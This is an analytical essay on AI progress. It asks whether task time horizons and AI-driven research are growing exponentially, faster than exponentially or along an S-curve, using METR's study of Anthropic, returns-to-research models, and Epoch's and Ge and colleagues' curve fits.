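Ryan Greenblatt claims that one kind of work has already entered the superexponential regime. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he discusses software engineering tasks that are cheap and easy to check and need few new ideas, such as writing a replacement for an existing program, where the AI can compare its version with the original. He estimated that, as of March 2026, public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks. That is around 20 times their horizon on METR's suite, and he had expected it to be about four times.

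Greenblatt's explanation is that the AI can recover from its errors. It writes a set of tests, runs them, fixes whatever fails and repeats. A bad decision rarely ruins the project, because a later test exposes it. If the AI can keep finding and repairing its mistakes, it can in principle finish a project of any length, so Greenblatt expects each doubling beyond some point to be easier than the last. AI companies can also train models more easily on this kind of work, because the results are easy to check.

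Part of Greenblatt's evidence is a C compiler (a program that translates C code into a form computers can run) that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. He also built a scaffold and gave it two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. The AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One result matched or beat a commercial product in some respects but lacked features and had bugs. The code quality was low, and Greenblatt had to remind the AI of its priorities and push it to continue.

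The AI did less well on tasks that depended on ideas. On an AI research problem where others had already found most of the improvements, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. It was bad at choosing which ideas to pursue and spent most of its time on small adjustments.

These results are stronger evidence that the horizon is long than that its doublings are getting faster. Redwood Research does not present a series of measured horizons for this kind of task, and a horizon twenty times as long as the one on METR's suite is only a little over four doublings ahead. A single exponential that started higher or doubled faster could also have reached this level.

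Greenblatt's forecast for the end of 2026 would be better evidence of a bend if it came true. He expects a 50% horizon of years to decades on these tasks, but a 90% horizon of hours or days. Even a 50% horizon of one year and a 90% horizon of one week would differ by a factor of 50. On METR's suite, the usual rate at which success falls with task length implies a factor of roughly 9 to 17. A gap as large as Greenblatt's would mean that success falls unusually slowly with length, as Lifland's theory predicts, although a mixture of very easy and very hard projects could produce the same gap.

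The upward bend in the trend may also be limited to this kind of work. Greenblatt thinks the horizon is two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from inside AI companies than on METR's suite. Most AI research takes a lot of resources to check or needs good judgement, and he thinks AI's judgement is improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks.

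## Can AI that does AI research make growth faster than exponential?

AI that does AI research can make growth faster than exponential if each doubling of research effort produces enough progress. Growth could then become infinite at a finite date. If each doubling produces less progress, growth would be exponential or slower. Published estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That speedup could come from a feedback loop that keeps accelerating progress or from a one-time shift to a faster but steady exponential rate.

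### Kurzweil's double exponential

Inventor Ray Kurzweil derived both kinds of growth in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He first assumed that the power of computers, $V$, is proportional to what people know about building them, $W$. He also assumed that this knowledge grows in proportion to the power of the computers, since engineers use today's machines to design the next ones:

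$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $dW/dt = c_1 c_2 W$. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size follows a single exponential, so this feedback alone doesn't shorten the doubling time.

Kurzweil then added money. If spending on computing grows exponentially at a rate $g$, and knowledge grows in proportion to spending as well as computing power, then

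$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c\,e^{gt}\,W, \qquad \ln W = \ln W_0 + \frac{c}{g}\left(e^{gt} - 1\right)$$

The logarithm of $W$ now grows exponentially, which makes $W$ a double exponential. Each time spending doubles, the doubling time of knowledge halves. If knowledge doubles every two years at first and spending doubles every four years, then after four years knowledge is doubling every year.

Kurzweil thought computing power had grown faster than exponentially. By his count, the computing power that a dollar buys took three years to double early in the twentieth century, two years in the middle of the century and one year by 2001.

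The derivation assumes that two trends will continue. Spending has to keep growing exponentially, which it cannot do forever if it grows faster than the economy. Knowledge also has to keep growing in proportion to the computing power applied to it, which means later discoveries can't take more computing power than earlier ones.

### Returns to research

Economists who study growth usually assume that discoveries get harder to make. For example, an AI company can remove duplicated text from its training data only once, and the next improvement of the same size will probably take more work. The returns to research, $r$, measure how quickly this happens. $r$ is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research to date doubles.

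Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so research goes twice as fast. But to double efficiency again, the total research done so far has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the last and gets it at twice the speed, so

$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r - 1}$$

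The table shows how long each doubling takes if the first takes 12 months.

| Returns to research | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | Slower than exponential |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | Single exponential |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | Infinite after 41 months |

With returns of 0.5, total research has to quadruple for efficiency to double. Even though the AI researchers work twice as fast after each doubling, the next one takes longer, and efficiency rises by the same amount every year. With returns of 2, total research only has to grow by about 41%, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

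Because the ratio between successive doubling times is constant, returns above 1 produce exactly the fixed-ratio curve. A ratio of 0.9, which AI 2027 used for the time horizon, corresponds to returns of about 1.18.

The table contains no double exponential. On a fixed number of chips, feedback produces either a finite-time singularity or no acceleration. Kurzweil's double exponential requires both growing resources and returns of exactly 1.

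Growing resources also change what happens if returns are below 1. Suppose the number of chips grows at a rate $g$. Research input then grows at $g$ plus the growth rate of software, $s$, because better software gets more research out of each chip. In the long run $s = r(g + s)$, which gives

$$s = \frac{r}{1-r}\,g$$

If people did the research and their number grew at the same rate $g$, software would grow at only $rg$. Handing the work to AI therefore multiplies the growth rate by $1/(1-r)$. With returns of $r = 0.5$, the growth rate doubles permanently, but software still grows as a single exponential.

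### Are returns above 1?

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists earlier estimates of the returns to software research by Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill. The last column below applies the formula above to each central estimate to show how much longer or shorter each doubling would be than the one before, if AI did all the research and the chips were held fixed.

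| Estimate | Field | Central returns | Range | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 15% longer |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 4% less time |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 11% less time |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 13% less time |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 28% less time |
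| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1 to 4 | from no change to 41% less time |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges also include values below 1, so these data can't rule out either a singularity or a slowdown.

Tadepalli argues that a single rate of return to research can't settle whether growth becomes faster than exponential, because AI can help research in two ways that can't replace each other. Better efficiency gets more work out of each chip on tasks AI can already do, while better capability increases the share of research tasks AI can do. The usual growth model implies that enough first-year students could match one brilliant researcher, which Tadepalli considers implausible for AI research.

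If efficiency improves and capability doesn't, the tasks that only people can do hold everything back. Suppose AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour, research can go at most

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

times as fast as people manage alone. The number $\sigma$ measures how well extra work on one kind of task makes up for a shortage of another. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, automating half the tasks allows research to go at most six times as fast. If the tasks can't make up for each other at all ($\sigma = 0$), it can go only twice as fast.

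If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, the company must spread the same AI labour over more tasks, and progress slows as discoveries get harder. An explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating without extra chips or staff, requires returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by comparing two growth rates. The AI work that a given amount of computing power can do has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 1.07, just above the threshold.

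Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, using METR's calculation that it has doubled every 131 days for models since 2023. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that about 46% of that growth comes from better software. Tadepalli concludes from the distribution of METR's task lengths that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, far above the threshold, even though the horizon grows only as a single exponential in the data.

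This second estimate depends on METR's tasks being a fair sample of AI research. METR chose them partly because a computer can score them, so they probably include too little of the work that is hardest to automate, such as setting research goals. The weakness of the efficiency estimate is that researchers disagree widely about how fast software improves. Tadepalli's range runs from about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year.

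Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times to combine their uncertainties. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest did. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, since the inputs only span the published evidence. The model also leaves out the computing power that companies need to train models and run experiments, so a shortage of it for either purpose could stop an explosion that the model allows.

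Cunningham and colleagues (2026) conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Like Tadepalli, they distinguish efficiency from capability, but they try to measure directly how strongly AI progress responds to its inputs instead of deriving this from a model of separate tasks. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced the work in July 2026 in METR's *Notes*, a series of informal research updates.

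Both results can be true. Tadepalli's condition describes long-run growth, once AI does nearly all research tasks. While people still do a large share of those tasks, the same returns can produce a much weaker feedback loop.

### Slower growth of computing power and staff

AI companies have so far increased all their resources very quickly, but they can't do so forever. If a company with 5,000 employees grew its workforce 2.4-fold a year, it would have more than 30 million employees after ten years. Money, chips and electricity limit computing power.

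Slower growth in computing power would lengthen the doubling time even if AI research continued as before. If software accounts for 46% of the horizon's growth and computing power for the rest, halving the growth of computing power would lengthen a 131-day doubling time to about 180 days, and stopping that growth would lengthen it to about 285 days.

The effect is larger if better software depends on more computing power, which researchers need for experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They point out that computing power and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and derive that the horizon's growth rate should be proportional to that of computing power. Halving the growth rate of computing power would then lengthen the horizon's doubling time from 131 days to 262.

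Using OpenAI's projections of its future computing power, the model projects that an 80% horizon of one month will arrive seven years later than if the past trend continued. The model assumes that there is no self-sustaining software loop, so the seven-year delay is an estimate of the effect of slower growth in computing power if AI that does AI research doesn't make up for it.

Whether automated researchers could make up for slower growth in computing power again depends on the returns. If returns are below 1, the long-run growth rate of software is proportional to $g$. If they are above 1, the loop can keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips, and slower growth in computing power only delays it. The AI Futures Model includes both forces, and slower growth in computing power and staff accounts for about one year of the model's shift to a later date for the superhuman coder.

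### METR's study of Anthropic

Outsiders had little direct evidence of the loop's strength until METR studied it inside Anthropic. METR researchers did work equivalent to that of two to three full-time employees there between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

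According to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes METR's report at length, Anthropic showed METR test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its training had become, and figures on computing power, staff numbers, code and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews and read internal surveys of how much AI helped each team. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

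In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, but METR could tell readers that it had done so and whether METR's conclusions depended on what was missing. METR submitted about 100 pages. According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the key evidence because it could help other developers go faster. METR's conclusions did depend on the missing information. Much of the removed evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

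METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Several different ranges have appeared alongside this figure, because they describe different things:

| Quantity | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement of the pace | about 2 times | 1.3 to 3 |
| Growth of Anthropic's own index since October 2025 | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
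| The same growth under other analysis choices | none given | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The calculation with models from all developers | 1.4 times | none given |

The overall judgement also draws on the interviews and the removed evidence, so its range is not a statistical interval. Bot Mutiny reports the last two rows and METR's two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

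The index is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Growth at 1.9 times the old rate means the company made as much progress in one year as it previously made in about two. Anthropic had reported 1.7 times in its documentation for the model Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October.

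### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR attributes most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%, to AI, but calls this estimate very uncertain. At 80%, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for about 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Those other causes probably mattered much more in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

METR is confident that training runs did not start to grow faster. If computing power kept contributing at the same rate, and software had accounted for 46% of progress, as in Tadepalli's calculation, software progress would have to almost triple in speed to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast. That would be a large change for about a year. The 46% was estimated for METR's horizon, however, and may not hold for Anthropic's index.

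Spending could still explain some of the speed-up, and economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano explain it this way. METR's finding about training runs doesn't rule this out, because money also pays for experiments, data, staff and AI agents that help researchers. If Anthropic gets more help from AI partly by paying to run more of it, the speed-up depends on both AI and a growing budget, as in Kurzweil's second equation.

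Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast.

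METR researcher Kwa (2026) instead tried to estimate how much coding agents raise researchers' productivity from the amount of code merged. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa argues that, if the code is of the same quality and no wordier, standard economic models all imply that coding agents more than double what each researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Even if he is right, the company's overall progress could speed up less than its individual researchers do, because experiments still need computing power and parallel projects can duplicate one another.

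People still direct the work. METR's interviewees said that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) similarly reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing goals. In Tadepalli's terms, choosing goals is a task left to people, and it limits how much running experiments faster can speed up everything else.

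### Doubts and replies

METR lists reasons its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. METR may also have given too little weight to causes other than AI.

On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further just before the study ended, and the index had sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice. METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress within 12 months. But it has little confidence in that finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis, so outsiders can't check it.

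METR also compared its evidence with what Anthropic had told the public in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public risk report described a considerable speed-up of less than twofold. In a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It said that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

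Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the main report, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed.

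Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. He accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the removed details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

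The result surprised some people who had expected AI to help less. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up either. Both had reason to doubt a large one, because diminishing returns and the need for computing power make it hard for any single input to double the overall pace.

### A continuing loop or a single step?

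A doubled rate doesn't reveal what will happen to the rate next. At least three different processes could have produced it.

The first is a boost that fades. Suppose AI suddenly doubles the amount of research done and then gets no better as an assistant, while research staff keep growing 2.4-fold a year. Software progress doubles at once, but within a year it falls to about 1.3 times the old pace, because the extra research uses up the easier discoveries. To keep progress at twice the old rate, AI's help has to keep growing.

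The second is a lasting increase in the growth rate. With returns of 0.5, AI that did all the research would eventually double the growth rate of software permanently. Anthropic's AI does not do all the research, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a permanent doubling doesn't require returns above 1.

In the third case, the rate keeps rising. METR's figure of 1.9 is the ratio of the growth rate after October 2025 to the rate before it. If the earlier period starts in March 2024, a double exponential whose doubling time halves about every 16 months gives the same ratio between the average rates in the two periods. Another year of data would distinguish the two explanations. If growth after October 2025 is exponential at a constant rate, growth from October 2026 to October 2027 would still be 1.9 times the original rate, while on the double exponential it would be about 3.2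 times.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says one could argue from the released models alone that capability jumped at Claude Mythos and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic calculated that Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the earlier trend on the company's index, equivalent to about five months of progress. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump, though they could still lie on a steeper straight line.

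Some of METR's evidence favours a loop. The estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added the newest models, as it would if the pace were still increasing, though the difference is well within the margin of error. METR also thinks that AI's share of the speed-up has grown since late 2025. If so, AI's contribution has been rising even where the total looks like a straight line, because it has replaced other causes that were fading. This is probably the study's best sign of a continuing loop, but it depends on METR's judgement about the causes, and the evidence for that judgement isn't public.

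Even a single step would make the dates much earlier. If the time horizon doubled every four months before the step and 1.9 times as fast after it, it would grow from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to 20,000 hours around the end of 2027. That is a few months earlier than on either bending curve that starts from a four-month doubling time, and almost two years earlier than on the four-month straight line. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times, the date could be between April 2027 and November 2028. These dates assume that Anthropic's index tracks the horizon as closely as Epoch's does, and that the new pace lasts.

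## Which curve fits the record best?

Two straight lines fit the record slightly better than any smoothly bending curve. One line covers older models, and a steeper one covers reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The margin is too small to rule out a double exponential. An S-curve on which progress was already slowing in mid-2025 does not fit the record.

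### Doubling times since 2019, 2023 and 2024

In January 2026, METR calculated the doubling time of the 50% horizon for three periods on both its older and newer task suites. Brackets show confidence intervals where METR gives them.

| Models released since | Older suite (170 tasks) | Newer suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
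| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not rerun the models from before 2023, so the 197 days combine new results with old ones.

The period that starts in 2019 contains the other two. The doubling time may have been shrinking all along, as on a double exponential, or it may have changed once, from one constant value to another. Noise could also produce the pattern, because the later periods contain fewer models and each model's horizon is uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction.

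A double exponential doesn't match all three doubling times on the newer suite very well. If its doubling time halves roughly every three years, it gives averages of about 197 days since 2019 and 131 since 2023, but about 115 since 2024, where METR found 89. Matching both the 131 and the 89 would require the doubling time to halve in less than a year. The curve would then be so flat early on that the horizon would double only about once in all the years before GPT-4, but it doubled almost three times between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone.

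The next table splits the record into separate periods. GPT-3.5's horizon is Lee's round figure, and the others are METR's estimates on the newer suite.

| Stretch | Growth of the 50% horizon | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.5 to 3.5 minutes | 130 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3.5 to 5 minutes | 830 |
| GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 5 to 60 minutes | 80 |
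| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 60 to 320 minutes | 113 |

Each of these rates is rough, but growth was unusually slow in the 14 months after GPT-4. At 131 days per doubling, the horizon would have grown more than ninefold in that time, but it grew by less than 50%. The period since 2023 includes this lull and the period since 2024 mostly misses it, which accounts for much of the difference between their doubling times of 131 and 89 days. The pace never drops on a double exponential, so if that is the true curve, the lull has to be noise.

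The evidence for acceleration also depends on the choice of tasks. On the older suite, the confidence intervals for the two longer periods overlap almost completely, so METR's data contained little evidence of acceleration since 2023 until METR changed the tasks. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulties and therefore a slightly different underlying trend. Still, later periods have shorter doubling times on both suites.

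Part of the speed-up may come from measuring difficulty in human time. Fithian estimates that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, and that outside this range difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Within the range, a small improvement in a model therefore lengthens its horizon a lot. The fastest stretch in the table runs from 5 to 60 minutes, and about 2.6 of its 3.6 doublings lie below 30 minutes. But the same effect makes the lull after GPT-4 harder to explain, because the horizon stayed between 3.5 and 5 minutes, where further doublings should have been easy.

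The 80% horizon also suggests that the fastest growth was temporary. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that this horizon stalled after GPT-4, climbed steeply until OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, and then returned to about its earlier slope. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed far ahead of the trend at 50% success, but at 80% it was close to the line through o3 and GPT-5.2.

Adding more models has hardly changed the average doubling time. Malo and colleagues fitted a line to leading models from 2023 to spring 2026, leaving out any with a horizon above 16 hours, and got a doubling time of 129 days (95% interval 102 to 154). That is two days shorter than METR's January figure. A few extra months of data would shorten the average by less than ten days on either a double exponential or a steeper straight line, so the small change doesn't help distinguish between them.

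### Epoch's test of eight curves

An exponential can fit the record well even if the trend is a double exponential. METR found that an exponential matched its horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) reports that the exponential accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. But an exponential fitted to an exact double exponential over the same six years would also account for about 98% if the doubling time halved every four years, and so shrank by almost two thirds over the period.

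Epoch AI's comparison from April 2026 is a harder test, because it judges each curve by how well it predicts measurements that Epoch left out of the fit. Epoch used four measures of capability:

| Measure | Earliest data cutoff for predictions | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | June 2024 | Two lines |
| METR's 50% horizon, as a logarithm | January 2024 | Two lines |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | Two lines |
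| WeirdML index | January 2025 | One line |

Epoch built the last two measures itself. For mathematics, it combined answers to individual questions from several benchmarks, ranging from school-level competition problems to FrontierMath, and put all models on one scale using the same kind of exam statistics as the ECI. WeirdML is a coding benchmark in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

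Epoch then fitted eight curves to each measure. Three consist of straight lines: a single line, a line that can change slope once if the data justify it, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Four others, including the quadratic and the double exponential, accelerate but stay finite, and the eighth is hyperbolic.

Epoch first fitted every curve to METR's horizon measurements for models released up to January 2024 and compared each curve's predictions with the later measurements. It then added the next model to the data, refitted the curves and compared again, repeating this until it reached the end of the record. Epoch measured prediction errors for the next model alone and for all models released within the next 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had chosen the six-month error as the main criterion in advance, as a compromise between testing a real forecast and working with a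 short record.

Small differences in error could easily be luck, so Epoch also removed one observation at a time and ranked the curves again each time. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns. Epoch repeated the analysis on four versions of the data. One kept only models that set a new record, another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two converted the record into daily values so that a burst of releases would not count as faster progress. The main conclusions were the same for all four.

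Two separate lines fit the first three measures best. Reasoning models started above the older line and improved two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves came close to the best fit on each measure, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because it limits attempts and tools in a way that differs from how companies have recently trained their models. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have focused their training. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

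The winning fit has an advantage over the smooth curves because it uses information about the models as well as their dates. It separates reasoning models from non-reasoning models, and the reason for doing so became clear only afterwards. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so nobody could have drawn the second line at the earliest cutoffs. Around the same time, companies also began to use much more reinforcement learning and to give models more computing power while they answer. Epoch's test is therefore stronger evidence that the pace changed around 2024 than that reasoning caused the change.

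Six-month errors also do little to distinguish a single exponential from a double exponential. Suppose both start with a four-month doubling time, and the double exponential's doubling time halves every two years. After six months, their horizons differ by about 10%, far less than the error in a single METR measurement. After three years, the double exponential's horizon is more than 100 times as long.

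### What two straight lines imply

If the steeper of Epoch's lines continues, the horizon doubles every four months, which is eightfold growth each year. On the double exponential just described, it grows about twelvefold in the first year and about 140-fold in the third.

The two fits also involve different assumptions about why progress sped up. On a double exponential, the pace keeps increasing without any particular event. On a pair of lines, it increased when companies adopted a new way of training models, and it will increase again only if there is another change of that importance. If such inventions arrived every few years and each one doubled the slope, the chain of straight lines would closely follow a double exponential, but we can't estimate from a single break how often to expect them.

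The slope could also fall back, as *METR Time Horizons* predicts. After two years of doubling every three and a half months instead of every seven, the horizon would be about ten times as long as it would otherwise have been, and it would then grow at the old pace from that higher level. Epoch's best fit describes the past equally well whether the pace of its second line continues or proves temporary.

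### How much depends on the breakpoint

Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026, show how much the slope of a fitted line can depend on where the analyst puts the break. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes how Anthropic fitted two lines to its own version of the ECI and tried two breakpoints.

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
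|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the breakpoint later hardly changes the slope before it but more than doubles the slope after it, because the second line then covers only the two months from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The blog's estimates of their scores, taken from Anthropic's chart, are about 153 and 161. Eight points in two months is a rate of 48 a year. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later, the rate would have been 32.

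Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. A fit that includes only record-setting models counts every jump ahead of the trend but leaves out models like Opus 4.7, which scored below Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 isn't a perfect comparison, though, because Mythos Preview was probably a much larger model. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use. He thinks the most likely explanations for the jump are chance and an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic couldn't repeat with every release.

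Forecasting AI Futures calculated that if the jump were the start of a new trend, with the horizon doubling every month, the horizon would reach about 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026. The author considered this unlikely and thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

Later results support the smaller of Anthropic's two ratios. METR's study of the company gave a ratio of 1.9, close to the 1.86 that Anthropic had calculated from far fewer models.

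The successive estimates don't show a clear further bend, though. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an estimate of about 1.7 came after the 1.86 and before the 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself.) A double exponential that gives a ratio of 1.9 in October 2026 would give about 1.7 in April, so Anthropic's 1.86 is slightly closer to what a steeper straight line would give. But the confidence interval around METR's figure is several times wider than that difference.

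### The S-curve

Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania argue that METR's data fit a slowdown as well as they fit steady doubling. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the last of which was OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. On their curve, growth started to slow on 6 June 2025.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best models METR had measured around that date had horizons of about 90 to 110 minutes on the older suite, so the curve should level off a little above three hours.

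Models were already passing that ceiling when the paper came out in February 2026. In December, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4.8 hours on the same task suite. That estimate alone was not decisive, because its confidence interval began at 1.8 hours. But Claude Opus 4.6's interval began at 5 hours, and the longest horizon Malo and colleagues list is 17.4 hours.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) uses the paper as its main example of people predicting a plateau too early. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also rewrote the text of AI 2027, so he has a stake in the argument. His other examples include official forecasts that solar power installation would level off, which were repeated year after year while installation kept growing.

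The S-curve fitted the earlier data closely partly because Ge and colleagues minimised the error in minutes, whereas METR minimises the error in the logarithm of the horizon. When the error is measured in minutes, the early models barely affect the fit. A 50% error in GPT-4's horizon adds about 7 to the sum of squared errors, while a 20% error in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's adds about 1,200. The S-curve therefore depends almost entirely on the last year of the data, when the horizon rose by a similar number of minutes with each new model.

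Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. They warn that the comparison isn't fair, because the methods minimise different errors and they tested each curve on the data used to fit it. They also fitted a more flexible exponential model, which includes METR's curve as a special case, and its error was 2,875. If both had minimised the same error, the flexible model would have fit at least as well as METR's curve, so the scores partly reflect the fitting method.

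Their more elaborate model is closer to Epoch's pair of lines. It splits a model's horizon into a base ability and a boost from reasoning, and multiplies the two:

$$H = \gamma_1 \cdot b(t) \cdot \big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(t)\big)$$

Here $b$ and $r$ are separate S-curves over time, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set their scale, and $r$ is zero for models that don't reason. In the fit, growth begins to slow in November 2024 for base ability and in June 2026 for reasoning. One ability is still rising fast while the other levels off, so their product can look like steady exponential growth for years. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several such curves eventually flattens unless new technologies keep adding factors to it.

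This model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, so it was also too low for early 2026. METR's original line, which reaches 167 hours in mid-2029 with a doubling time of about seven months, gives roughly two and a half hours for February 2026. That is half the lower bound of Claude Opus 4.6's interval. The series ends with models from April 2026 and METR no longer updates it, so it can't show whether growth slowed after July.

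It is still plausible that each training method eventually stops producing gains, even though this fit failed. In both Epoch's two lines and the model of Ge and colleagues, the recent growth comes from reasoning. They differ on how long reasoning can keep improving, which a fit to the rising part of the curve can't establish. METR avoids logistic fits for this reason. *Position*, a later version of the paper for the machine learning conference ICML, still puts the turning point in the past, but says its aim is to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast.

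Astral Codex Ten suggests a rule for people who have no detailed model of AI progress. On average, a trend should last about as long again as it has lasted already. If it has lasted $a$ years, the rule gives

$$P(\text{it ends within } x \text{ years}) = \frac{x}{a + x}$$

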